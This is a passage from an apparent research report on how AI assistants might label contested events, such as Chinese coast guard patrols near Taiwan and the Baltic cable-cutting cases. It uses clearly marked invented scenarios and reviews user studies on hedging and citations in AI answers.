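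Beijing has kept using the word "routine" since then, while Taipei has used several descriptions. The July entry below comes from gCaptain's *China Coast Guard Patrols Waters East of Taiwan, Angering Taipei* (2026). The October entry comes from gCaptain's *Taiwan Says China Harassing Shipping With East Coast Patrol* (2026) and China Military's *China Coast Guard conducts law enforcement patrols east of Taiwan Island* (2026).

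| Date | Beijing's description | Taipei's description |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 June | Special law-enforcement operation | "Gray zone" pressure |
| 31 July | Routine law enforcement | A political operation to expand Beijing's control |
| 31 October | Routine law-enforcement patrol | Harassment of shipping under a fictional jurisdiction |
| 30 November | Routine law-enforcement patrol | A violation of international law |

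The November patrol came two days after local elections in which Taiwan's ruling party made large gains. gCaptain's *Taiwan Condemns Post-election Chinese Coast Guard Patrol* (2026) puts one Chinese ship 53 nautical miles east of Orchid Island and another 186 nautical miles east of Green Island. Both islands are off Taiwan's southeast coast. China had by then publicised at least seven such patrols. Taiwanese officials believe China is practising for a blockade.

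"Routine" is now accurate in one sense, because the patrols happen about once a month. But the word also suggests that nothing unusual is at stake, which is the point in dispute. Tang and Shen argue in *The Performative Strategy Of Cross-Strait Maritime Coercion* (2026) that the repetition is deliberate. Their main example is a radio message from 30 December 2025, when 14 Chinese coast guard ships and 14 warships were exercising around Taiwan. A Chinese officer told a Taiwanese vessel that "we are all Chinese", asked its crew to communicate in Chinese, and warned that pursuing independence was "a dead end".

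Tang and Shen argue that the officer was acting as an authority with the right to choose the language of the conversation. If officers do this in hundreds of encounters, people may come to treat that authority as normal. They cite Scarborough Shoal, a reef that China seized in 2012, as a precedent, though they accept that it had no residents and no coast guard replying. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because it concerns a slow change in what people expect.

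An assistant could add to the repetition without anyone intending it. Xinhua's *China Coast Guard patrols waters east of Taiwan Island* (2026) attributes most of its report to a coast guard spokesperson, Jiang Lue. In the last paragraph, though, the state news agency says in its own voice that Taiwan is part of China and that the patrols are lawful. The October story on China Military came from China Daily and rests on the same spokesperson. An assistant that retrieved all three outlets would have three pages that rely on the same source. It could naturally summarize them as "China conducted a routine law-enforcement patrol," which would present Beijing's description as fact.

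### Patrol, quarantine and blockade in law

| Term | What happens | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement patrol | A coast guard or civilian agency watches, questions and sometimes inspects ships | Lawful only where the state has jurisdiction, and only for the purposes it covers |
| Quarantine | A state controls which ships or cargoes may reach a place | No agreed legal definition, so it depends on what the ships actually do |
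| Blockade | Armed forces stop ships of every country from entering or leaving a coast | A method of warfare, and an act of aggression if a state starts it without a lawful reason |

Calling something a law enforcement patrol assumes that the state has laws it can enforce there. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state has sovereignty out to 12 nautical miles and some customs and immigration powers out to 24. Its exclusive economic zone extends out to 200 miles, where it controls fishing and seabed resources but other countries' ships may sail freely.

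Both Chinese ships in the November report were far more than 24 miles from Taiwan's islands. They had a right to sail there no matter whose zone it is, so Taipei has a much stronger legal complaint about Beijing's claim of jurisdiction than about the ships' presence. Even if Taiwan's waters were China's, rights over fish and seabed minerals would not let a Chinese officer stop a passing merchant ship to check its destination.

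A blockade has much clearer rules. By long-standing custom, the state imposing one must declare it, enforce it effectively and apply it to ships of all nations. In 1974 the UN General Assembly defined aggression to include a blockade of a state's ports or coasts by another state's armed forces. Under that definition, the term "state" does not depend on recognition or UN membership, but Beijing would still say that Taiwan is not a state.

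The UN Charter allows self-defence after an "armed attack". It does not use the phrase "act of war", and it mentions blockades only as something the Security Council may order. *How Beijing could throttle Taiwan without firing a shot*, a 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, therefore oversimplifies when it describes a naval blockade as an act of war under the Charter that would activate commitments to collective self-defence. The United States has had no defence treaty with Taiwan since 1980. But its Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 treats an attempt to settle Taiwan's future by "boycotts or embargoes" as a matter of grave concern, so Washington could respond without calling China's actions a blockade.

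The best-known quarantine is the American one around Cuba. On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the navy would stop ships carrying offensive weapons to the island, where the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles. His advisers preferred "quarantine" because "blockade" implied a state of war. The measure was also narrower than a blockade. On 26 October American sailors boarded the freighter Marucla, found no weapons and let it continue. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, still called the quarantine an act of aggression.

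Lawyers still disagree about whether the 1962 US quarantine of Cuba was legal. State Department lawyers relied on a vote of the Organization of American States, since the UN Charter lets regional bodies help keep the peace. Critics replied that such bodies need the Security Council's permission to use force, and that no armed attack had taken place. A Chinese quarantine of Taiwan would be harder to defend with the American argument, because it is unlikely that any regional organisation would endorse it.

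China would probably make a different argument. According to the Lowy Institute, its coast guard law, its maritime traffic safety law and a 2024 coast guard order let officers board and detain foreign ships in waters that China claims. Beijing could say that it was enforcing customs rules on its own territory. But a country cannot extend its powers over foreign ships by passing a domestic law. The argument also conflicts with a precedent from the American Civil War, when Britain maintained that a government could not close rebel-held ports by decree and had to blockade them instead, which meant accepting the rules of war.

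Beijing is therefore unlikely to use either word. *Maritime issues need framework for a crisis* (Yeh, 2026) reports on an October 2026 conference in Taipei where the Taiwanese researcher Lee Jyun-yi said China would more probably speak of "law enforcement", "maritime governance" or "rights protection". He considered a quarantine a political and military attack. Another speaker, Lee Changhyung of the Korean Institute for Asian Strategy Studies, distinguished a quarantine from a military blockade and said a quarantine would be harder to define. An assistant that waited for both governments to agree on "quarantine" would probably never use the word.

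### An invented inspection off Kaohsiung

Suppose that at 7 a.m. a Chinese coast guard ship orders a gas tanker to stop 60 nautical miles from Kaohsiung, Taiwan's largest port, and officers go aboard. By 8 a.m., Taiwan's coast guard has published the radio recording, and a Chinese spokesperson has called the boarding a routine safety inspection.

By hour 12, Chinese officers have boarded three ships and turned one away. China's transport ministry has announced that every ship bound for Kaohsiung must first send its cargo list to Chinese customs. Taipei calls this a blockade, Beijing calls it traffic management, and Washington says it is watching closely.

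By day 3 the officers have boarded 15 ships and turned away four. Another 20 have changed course because insurers raised their prices, although most ships still get through. Chinese warships are waiting nearby, but nobody has fired. The American president has called the boardings an "illegal quarantine".

| | Accurate | Premature | Too timid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | Chinese officers have boarded a tanker bound for Kaohsiung. Beijing calls it a safety inspection. Taipei denies that China has any authority there. | China has started a blockade. | China is carrying out a routine patrol. |
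| Hour 12 | China is now deciding which ships may reach Kaohsiung, which analysts would call a quarantine. Taipei calls it a blockade, and Beijing calls it traffic management. | China has committed an act of war. | Ships bound for Kaohsiung face new customs paperwork. |
| Day 3 | China is enforcing a partial quarantine. Lawyers disagree about whether it amounts to a blockade, since many ships still get through and the navy has not stopped any. | The United States is now obliged to defend Taiwan. | China and Taiwan disagree about who controls these waters. |

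The overcautious answers for hour 12 and day 3 are true, but the day 3 answer leaves out the four ships that China has turned away by then in the invented crisis. The same answer would have been a fair summary of the real patrols in June.

An assistant could choose the word by asking whether a ship that refuses inspection can still reach port. If it can, "patrol" is defensible. Otherwise China is controlling access, and "quarantine" is accurate whatever Beijing's motives are. The test works by hour 12 because it depends on conduct that anybody can observe. "Blockade" takes more judgement because China's coast guard has been under military command since 2018, so the "armed forces" may be involved even though no navy ship has stopped anyone.

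In the first hour, the assistant would find the Chinese and Taiwanese statements, a few agency reports and many older pages about the patrols since June. The older pages often use the phrase "routine law-enforcement patrol" and describe radio contacts, not boardings, so an answer based on them would understate what had changed. By hour 12, a search for "quarantine" would also bring up think-tank articles written before the crisis, such as the Lowy Institute's, which calls a quarantine "war by other means". Relying on those articles could make the answer too severe.

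A user in Taipei might ask whether China has started a blockade, or how long the gas will last. The Lowy Institute puts Taiwan's reserves of liquefied natural gas at only 14 days, so an accurate answer to the second question might cause more alarm than any label. A user in Washington might ask whether this is an act of war. A user in Berlin might ask why China is inspecting ships near Taiwan, which sounds neutral but presupposes that China's actions are inspections.

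Taipei's own choices would also affect the label. According to the Lowy article, sending the coast guard would seem to accept that the dispute is a civil matter, but sending the navy would let Beijing accuse Taiwan of militarising a customs check. An assistant that reported "Taiwan sends warships to confront Chinese inspectors" would get the facts right but adopt Beijing's account of who escalated.

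### The Fitburg and the Eagle S

On the morning of 31 December 2025, the cargo ship Fitburg was crossing the Gulf of Finland on its way from St Petersburg to Israel, dragging an anchor chain and part of an anchor along the seabed. It damaged two telecommunications cables between Finland and Estonia. Finnish authorities seized the ship the same day.

The Finnish authorities took much longer to classify what had happened. MarineLink's *Finnish Police Suspect Four People in Subsea Cable Breach* (2026) reported in June that police had named four suspects and passed the case to prosecutors. Prosecutors charged the captain and the bosun, the crew member responsible for the anchor. According to Helsinki District Court's *Käsittelytiedote* (2026), the trial began on 8 September. On 5 November the court sentenced the captain, a Russian, to three and a half years in prison and the bosun, an Azerbaijani,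 to two years and ten months. gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member for Baltic Sea Cable* (2026) reports that both men deny wrongdoing and that the captain will appeal.

The court found that they had acted intentionally. Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026), a Finnish news report, gives the reasoning:

- The anchor's locking mechanism worked, and the anchor was up when the ship left St Petersburg.
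- A drag mark on the seabed ran back to the edge of Russian waters, so somebody had lowered the anchor before the ship left them.
- The ship dragged it for about 130 kilometres, across nine cables and a gas pipeline.
- The crew raised it only after Finnish authorities had contacted the ship, and the bosun helped to keep the ship moving for about two hours after the first call.

The judges concluded that the captain and the bosun must have known the anchor was down and carried on, though the prosecution did not allege that the captain had ordered it lowered or that the bosun had lowered it. They also found that the purpose was to cause society as much damage as possible, and that only chance had limited the harm. The verdict is open to appeal, and the reported findings do not establish that the Russian state directed the two men.

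The English name of the crime, *törkeä tuhotyö* in Finnish, depends on who translates it. The Reuters report on gCaptain calls it "aggravated sabotage", while Helsinki District Court called the same offence "aggravated criminal mischief" in its English notice on the Eagle S, an earlier case. To an English reader, "sabotage" suggests a hostile state and "mischief" suggests minor vandalism. An assistant answering in English could find and use either translation without making a mistake.

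The Eagle S, a tanker linked to Russia, dragged its anchor for about 90 kilometres on 25 December 2024 and damaged five cables. Helsinki District Court dismissed the criminal case (*District Court judgment in the criminal case involving the tanker EAGLE S*, 2025). It found that the anchor had fallen because its securing mechanism failed, and classified the event as an "incident of navigation".

This classification decided who could hold a trial. *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026), on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, explains that under Article 97 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the ship's flag state or the crew members' own countries may prosecute after such an incident. In August 2026 the Helsinki Court of Appeal disagreed with the lower court and sent the case back for trial, although the three officers had already left Finland. *Finland appeals court revives case against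 Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the appeal court accepted that the anchor's first drop could have been accidental. But the crew then told Finnish authorities that both anchors were up and sailed on for more than three hours, cutting four more cables, and the court ruled that this was no longer an accident.

| | Eagle S | Fitburg |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the damage | 25 December 2024 | 31 December 2025 |
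| Cables damaged | Five | Two |
| How the anchor came down | Its securing mechanism failed, according to the first court | Somebody lowered it, according to the court |
| Intent to damage the cables | Prosecutors did not allege it | The court found it |
| Position in November 2026 | No verdict on the charges | Two convictions, with an appeal coming |

A Reuters report on gCaptain in October 2025 said prosecutors had not provided enough evidence that the Eagle S crew dragged the anchor intentionally. The court's notice states that there was no allegation that the defendants had damaged the cables on purpose. The charge was that they knew the anchor winch was in poor repair and neglected their duties. A reader of the news report could easily think prosecutors had tried to prove sabotage and failed.

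Expert opinion was divided too. After the 2025 dismissal, The Moscow Times (2025) wrote that many experts and political leaders saw the suspected sabotage as part of a Russian "hybrid war". Yet officials from several countries on the North and Baltic seas told Martin's publication that their governments were increasingly confident the incidents were accidents. The later Fitburg verdict weakens that view for one ship, but it doesn't show that the other cable breaks were deliberate.

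### What NATO's treaty requires

Finland and Estonia both belong to NATO, so people often ask whether a broken cable could lead to war. Under Article 4 of the alliance's treaty, members will consult whenever any of them believes its territory, independence or security is under threat. A member requesting talks does not have to prove who did what. Poland requested them after the Russian drones of September 2025.

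Article 5 applies only after an "armed attack". Each ally must then help the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which may or may not include force. Every member has to agree before NATO acts as an alliance. NATO has said since 2016 that hybrid operations could amount to an armed attack, but has never published a list of the acts that would.

A cut cable would be a difficult case for Article 5. In 1986 the International Court of Justice reserved "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, and two damaged telecom cables with no casualties fall far short of what most people would put in that category. The Fitburg was also outside Finnish territorial waters. Article 6, which sets out where Article 5 applies, covers the allies' territory, forces, ships and aircraft but doesn't mention cables. The allies would also need evidence that a state was responsible.

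NATO has handled uncertainty about attribution before. On 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington, it declared that Article 5 would apply if investigators found that the attack had come from abroad. It confirmed that the article applied on 2 October, after the United States had presented its evidence. An assistant could answer a question about a cable in the same conditional way.

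### An invented cable break

On a stormy January night, a power cable and a data cable between Estonia and Finland fail within 15 minutes of each other. An hour later, the operators have confirmed the faults but do not know the cause. Amateur ship-watchers have posted the name of a cargo ship that left a Russian port and crossed both cables. An Estonian minister has written that it is hard to believe in coincidences.

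By hour 12 Finnish officers have boarded the ship and found an anchor missing. The captain blames the storm, and Moscow denies involvement. Estonia has asked for consultations under Article 4.

By day 3, a survey vessel has found a 60-kilometre drag mark, and radio records show the crew said both anchors were up. One newspaper quotes unnamed officials calling it sabotage, and another quotes officials calling it an accident.

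| | Accurate | Premature | Too timid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | Two cables have failed and nobody has established why. People online are naming a ship, but the authorities have not confirmed a link. | Russia has cut two cables. | A storm has damaged two cables. |
| Hour 12 | A ship with a missing anchor crossed both cables and probably damaged them. Nobody has shown that it was deliberate. Article 4 talks are not a decision to use force. | NATO is preparing to answer an attack. | The cause is completely unknown. |
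| Day 3 | The crew sailed on for hours with an anchor down and gave false information. That makes a simple accident less likely, but it doesn't prove sabotage or an order from Moscow. | Russia ordered the sabotage. | Investigators are still looking into a technical fault. |

"A storm has damaged two cables" is premature, even though it appears too timid, because nobody has established that a storm was the cause either. An assistant can make an unsupported claim even when its explanation is reassuring.

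"Russia attacked the cables" combines several claims, each of which depends on the one before. With invented probabilities for hour 12, the calculation looks like this:

| Claim | Chance, if the previous claim is true | Chance that everything so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| The ship's anchor broke the cables | 95% | 95% |
| The crew knew that it was dragging | 70% | 67% |
| They meant to damage the cables | 50% | 33% |
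| A government directed them | 50% | 17% |

No single step looks unlikely, but the full accusation has only about a one in six chance of being true. Suppose the evidence on day 3 raises the second figure to 95% and the third to 60%. The chance that the crew acted deliberately then rises to 54%, and the chance that a government directed them rises to 27%. By then, "Nobody knows anything" is a poor answer, but "Russia did it" is still more likely to be wrong than right. In the Fitburg case, the court took ten months to find that the equivalent of the first three claims was true, and the reported verdict did not establish the fourth.

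Much of what an assistant found would encourage readers to skip steps. MarineLink's report on the Fitburg investigation ends by placing the incident in a "string" of outages since Russia invaded Ukraine, and gCaptain tags its report of the verdict "baltic sea sabotage". The background is accurate, but readers who see it attached to a new, unexplained break will tend to infer a pattern.

A user in Tallinn might ask whether Russia is attacking Estonia. Another, writing in Russian, the first language of about a quarter of Estonia's population, might ask why Estonia is blaming Russia again. Both questions take something for granted, and the best answer to each contains the same facts, including that a minister hinted at Russia before anyone had evidence. A user in Berlin might ask whether it was sabotage, and one in Washington whether Article 5 means war with Russia. An assistant can answer the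 last question firmly at hour 1, because the treaty's wording doesn't depend on the investigation.

### Where the choice of word could matter most

In the Baltic, officials would settle the questions with the most serious consequences. Finnish officers can seize a ship within hours, as they did with the Fitburg, without a public consensus about sabotage. Prosecutors choose the charge, and all the allies have to agree before NATO acts. An assistant that called an incident an attack too early might increase public pressure on a small government, but it would be adding to what ministers and newspapers were already saying.

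An assistant may have more influence in the months afterwards, when few people follow the case. Someone who asks about the Eagle S could get an answer based on the many October 2025 pages reporting that a court dismissed the case as an incident of navigation. The 2026 appeal ruling makes that answer badly out of date. Answers that report the Fitburg convictions could also become out of date if the captain wins his appeal.

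In the Taiwan case, officials could take longer to settle on a word. Foreign leaders might hesitate for a day or more, because calling the inspections a blockade would bring demands for a military response. During that time Beijing and Taipei would each promote a label, and a user in Berlin or Washington with no firm view might take one from an assistant. Most users in Taipei would already have made up their minds. Once an American president chose a word, it would probably prevail, as Kennedy's did, but an assistant could still help people understand its legal implications.

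Calling the inspections a blockade too early also has a downside. The Lowy Institute points out that a quarantine would work largely through insurance, because captains avoid waters that are too expensive to insure. Insurers have better sources than a chatbot, but if shipping managers and their customers believed on the first morning that Taiwan was under blockade, some would divert cargo that could still have got through, and Beijing would gain part of a blockade's effect without stopping another ship.

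The opposite error, calling coercion routine, is harder to notice and correct. Police or a court will eventually contradict a false report of sabotage in the Baltic, even if some people go on believing it. No court is likely to rule on what the patrols east of Taiwan were, and fact-checkers would rarely object to "routine". The simplest remedy is to attribute the word to Beijing every time, and to add that the patrols began in June 2026 and that Taipei disputes China's authority to conduct them.

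## Whether stating uncertainty and citing sources reduce the influence

An AI assistant that attributes the word "routine" to Beijing is citing a source. Citing sources and stating uncertainty are the two safeguards that people propose most often for AI assistants. Either might improve the answer itself, or change how readers use the answer if they notice it. Ideally, readers would rely less on wrong answers and as much as before on right ones.

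Most of the evidence comes from other topics. Researchers have tested people on medical questions, car comparisons, trivia and American domestic policy, mostly with questions that have a correct answer. NPR did test chatbots on disputed news events, but it graded their answers and didn't measure how readers reacted to them.

### What people do with an uncertain answer

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web, and three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. One of these three groups saw answers without hedges. For the other two, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and in general terms for the other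 ("It's not clear, but...").

| | No AI | Plain answers | "I'm not sure, but..." | "It's not clear, but..." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

The first-person hedge significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. The general hedge had weaker effects, which could have been due to chance. People without the AI did best, but only because the AI was wrong half the time.

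Kim and colleagues then separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. These are the shares of people who answered correctly when the AI's answer had no hedge and when it had one:

| Type of hedge | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% without, 89.2% with | 43.6% without, 52.0% with |
| General | 94.8% without, 83.1% with | 32.8% without, 48.0% with |

A hedge therefore helps when the AI is wrong and does some harm when it is right. If an assistant hedged every answer, the net effect on its users' accuracy would be

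change = (1 − *r*) × gain when wrong − *r* × loss when right

where *r* is the share of its answers that are right. For the first-person hedge the gain is 8.4 points and the loss 3.0, so hedging everything helps only if fewer than about 74% of the answers are right. For the general hedge the limit is about 57%. These limits are rough, because the comparison was exploratory and some of the differences are small. Still, if an assistant were right nine times in ten, hedging every answer in the first person would make its users about two points less accurate. Hedges work better on the answers most likely to be wrong.

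Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, tested a warning that did match the errors. They asked 120 people to use an AI search tool to find which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. Some saw a measurement coloured red if the model had given that number a probability of 50% or less, some also saw the more probable numbers in green, and the rest saw no colours. In the last task, the tool's first answer was often wrong, and the wrong number was red for those who saw colours. The right car was chosen by 26% of people without colours, 53% of those who saw red, and 58% of those who saw red and green. Accuracy on the easier tasks was high with or without colours.

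In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed search results on nine subjects, including gun control, inflation and vaccines, to 4,927 people chosen to represent American adults. Highlighting the passages in which the AI had low confidence made people trust the results less and made them less willing to share them. Highlighting both high- and low-confidence passages also lowered trust, but by less.

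These findings are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Li and Aral measured trust and willingness to share, not whether people reached the right conclusion. Lower trust in an answer makes people more accurate if the answer is wrong and less accurate if it is right. The effect also depends on whether warnings appear where the errors are. Spatharioti and colleagues placed them there, whereas Kim and colleagues assigned hedges at random.

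The effect of a warning also depends on what people can do about it. In the car experiment, they could ask again and would usually get the right number, and most of those who saw colours did. Three hours after an explosion, asking again can't reveal a cause that nobody has found. Li and Aral's participants clicked less and spent less time on results with highlighting, so doubt may have led them to move on instead of checking.

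People also disagree about what "confidence" means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*. Some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. In a separate experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that confidence and source indicators had small effects on how people judged a chatbot, which disappeared once people learned whether its answer was correct.

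The choice between "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear" also affects accuracy, because the first describes the assistant and the second describes the evidence. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 21% of people who saw the first-person hedge attributed it to the AI's own limits, compared with 7% of those who saw the general hedge. After an unexplained explosion, "I'm not sure" could suggest that somebody else knows the cause. "Nobody has established the cause" is more accurate, even though the general hedge had the weaker effect in the experiment.

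In both versions, however, the hedge came before a guess. An answer such as "It's not clear, but it seems to be an attack" still gives readers a label. An assistant can also answer a question about a military event without guessing, but none of these experiments tested that. Leaving out the guess may reduce the influence more than hedging does, because readers have no label to remember.

### One disclaimer or four statements

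Many assistants display a standing notice that they can make mistakes, but because it is the same for every answer, readers can't use it to decide which answers to doubt. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment with 400 people that tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced reliance on wrong answers in at least some versions, but they generally didn't help people tell when to rely on the AI. In some versions, people became more confident after relying on it unwisely.

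A general disclaimer is especially unsuitable for a military event because some parts of the event are usually much clearer than others. The Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025 is a good example. "Details are still emerging, and some information may be wrong" would have been true in the first days. It would also have cast as much doubt on who sent the drones as on whether they came on purpose. An answer that took the four questions from the first section separately could have read as follows:

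| Question | Statement in the first days |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Poland counted 19 incursions and said its own and NATO forces had shot down at least three drones. Nobody has confirmed what hit a house in Wyryki-Wola. |
| Who did it? | Poland and NATO say the drones were Russian. They came during a Russian attack on Ukraine. Russia says it had no targets in Poland. |
| Did they mean it? | Poland's foreign minister says yes. NATO has not reached a conclusion. |
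| What does it count as? | NATO calls it a violation of its airspace. It has not called it an armed attack. |

Someone who had read online that Ukraine sent the drones could take the general disclaimer as support for that story, but the separate statements would give them much less reason to do so.

More detailed uncertainty scores can, however, lead people to rely more on the AI. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants saw either no uncertainty scores or scores for the whole answer, each reasoning step, or each word. None of the scores made people more accurate. Scores for each word made people agree with the AI more often (73% of the time, up from 67%). With scores for each step, people opened a link on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead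 of 34%.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people who saw a score for each step felt able to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. Four careful statements about a drone incursion could have the same effect. But the scores in the experiment were the model's estimates of its own reliability, which are often too high, whereas readers can check a claim about the world such as "NATO has not reached a conclusion." The separate statements therefore still seem better than a single disclaimer.

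Caveats also have to come early. When NPR's researchers asked Meta AI about a false story that thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, its answer attributed the story to a French magazine that had not published it. A warning that no official source had confirmed the numbers appeared only in the sixth paragraph. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats were better than nothing but not much of an excuse if readers had to scroll past the false story to reach them.

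### Links that people trust without opening

Links to sources often make people trust an answer without checking it. In Li and Aral's experiment, adding links raised trust in the AI's results and willingness to share them, and broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones. Links also encouraged people to click and spend more time on the results. They raised trust significantly on three of the nine subjects, including inflation and civilian oversight of the police, but not on gun control or immigration, perhaps because people already had firm views on those.

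Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some people saw citations to relevant web pages, while others saw citations to pages from earlier participants' questions, which were usually unrelated to the answer. Citations raised trust even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

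People checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, and even holding the mouse over a citation number to see the address counted as a check. They gave lower ratings to answers they had checked. When they had checked random citations, they trusted the answers about as much as answers with no citations (7.55 and 7.73). Checking may have exposed the bad citations, but people who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to check it, and the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to check. In an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, *Show me the evidence* (2026) quotes a participant who said they checked because of distrust.

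Stating uncertainty might encourage more people to check the source. The pilot study *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park) gave people trivia answers, each with a source that either supported the answer or was about something unrelated. Half of the answers included the phrase "I'm not sure". People opened the source 70% of the time with that phrase and 30% without it. After opening it, they accepted 58% of the answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

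The pilot had only six participants, so it justifies a larger study but doesn't show that the combination works. Sohn and colleagues also report that uncertainty lowered acceptance more when the source was unrelated (from 60% to 50%) than when it matched (from 63% to 57%). Each condition had 60 answers, so acceptance fell by six answers with an unrelated source and by four with a matching one, a difference of two answers.

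Citations can help people spot mistakes when the linked pages are accurate. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested this in two studies. In the first, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer factual questions. Participants got the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked its sources. In the second, a larger controlled experiment, participants relied less on wrong answers when the answers included sources. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that participants in the larger experiment opened a source only 22–28% of the time. It also reports that the researchers had made sure the sources were correct, but nobody can do that in the first hours of a crisis.

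Many chatbot answers mention a source without linking to it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. Of the answers that gave users something to check, 31.9% referred to research, reports, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The saved conversations may be missing some links that users saw on screen, and they end in October 2025, so current products may include links more often. Even so, a phrase such as "according to reports" can sound like evidence when readers have no link to follow.

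A link can also fail to support the sentence next to it. NPR reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Most of these claims had no citation, and a small fraction were invented.

Matching citations to claims more accurately would not solve the problem of frames. Suppose an answer calls an explosion an "attack" and links to a newspaper that used the word, although nobody has established the cause. The citation is genuine, and a reader who opens it will find the label confirmed. The experiments used unrelated or invented sources, which are much easier to notice. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) warns that even a correctly cited passage can be false or misleading without context.

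Citations can therefore strengthen a frame. Most readers won't open them, as the surveys in the sixth section also suggest, but will trust the label more because the citations are there. Readers who do open them may find several pages that repeat one news agency's report and mistake them for independent confirmation.

A more useful citation would show the evidence itself. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes citations that opened the analysis behind a chatbot's claim about data. Compared with no explanation, these citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less so. A similar citation in a news answer would quote the sentence that supports the claim and note how the source's author knew it. In NPR's test, ChatGPT came close to this when answering a question about a petition against Taiwan's president. It said the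 numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

### Asking for the evidence again

Readers can also ask for the evidence themselves, which takes one more message. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he asks a chatbot to take a "second whack" at a question by looking at the evidence and sources and summarising them. He says the second answer is usually better.

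The ChatGPT study with 16 people is a reason to expect only a limited effect from stating uncertainty and citing sources. Participants answered each question once and then tried follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They kept their answer in 44 of 47 cases and changed a wrong answer to a right one in the other three. The study took place in June 2024, and many of the first answers were already correct, which left limited room to improve.

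A second request may be more useful for breaking news, since new reports may have appeared. But as the fourth section described, some models treat established facts as open questions when users press them for "balance", so asking what evidence supports a claim is safer than asking for a different conclusion. A good follow-up question is which sources saw the event or examined the site themselves, and which only repeat somebody else.

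### Rewriting a faulty answer

The invented port explosion from the fourth section, which investigators could not explain after three hours, can show how wording might help. Suppose an assistant gives this answer, with links to a news agency and two newspapers that copied its report:

> Reports indicate that a suspected attack by the neighbouring country killed two workers at a port fuel depot today. The neighbour denies involvement, but a minister said it had every reason to strike. This is a developing story, so please verify important details.

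The answer already cites sources through links and states uncertainty through a general warning and the words "suspected" and "denies", but most readers would still conclude that the neighbour had attacked. It can be fixed in five steps.

1. **Describe the act before naming it.** "An explosion at a port fuel depot killed two workers today" contains everything that is certain. "Suspected attack" goes, because nobody has found the cause.
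2. **Replace the general warning with the open question.** "Investigators have not found the cause" tells readers what is missing. "Please verify important details" asks them to check something they have no means of checking.
3. **Give each party's words with its name.** The minister said that the neighbour "had every reason to do it". The assistant changed this to "strike", which adds a label the minister had not used. The answer should quote the original words and mention that the minister gave no evidence, if that is the case.
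4. **Say where the sources got their information.** The three links are really one source. The answer should also include the local report about a faulty valve, which the first version left out.
5. **Give the time, and say what evidence would change the answer.** A reader who finds the answer the next day will then know that it may be out of date and what to look for.

The result might be:

> An explosion at a port fuel depot killed two workers around noon today. As of 3 p.m., investigators had not found the cause. A minister said the neighbouring country, which denies involvement, "had every reason to do it" but gave no evidence. Local reporters say a faulty valve started a fire at the depot in 2019. Newspapers calling the explosion an attack all rely on one agency's report. Traces of explosives would point to an attack, and damage starting at a valve would point to an accident.

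The new answer is about twice as long, and many people will stop reading after a sentence or two, so the first two sentences have to be enough by themselves.

The answer still isn't neutral. Repeating the minister's remark spreads an unsupported suspicion, but leaving it out would hide something many readers have already heard and may be asking about. Listing the valve next to the remark could also suggest that an accident and an attack are equally likely, when past explosions at fuel depots might show that one is much more common. If reliable figures exist, the answer should give them.

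Quoting each side's term works best while the question is open. Once the evidence favours one description, presenting both as equal would mislead readers. An answer in 2026 that said Ukraine calls the conflict a war and Russia calls it a special military operation would be accurate, but would leave out that the conflict is a war. None of the experiments described here tested these wording rules. Researchers could test them fairly easily by randomly assigning people to read one of the two port answers, then asking what caused the explosion and how the government should respond.

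### When caution helps the side that benefits from doubt

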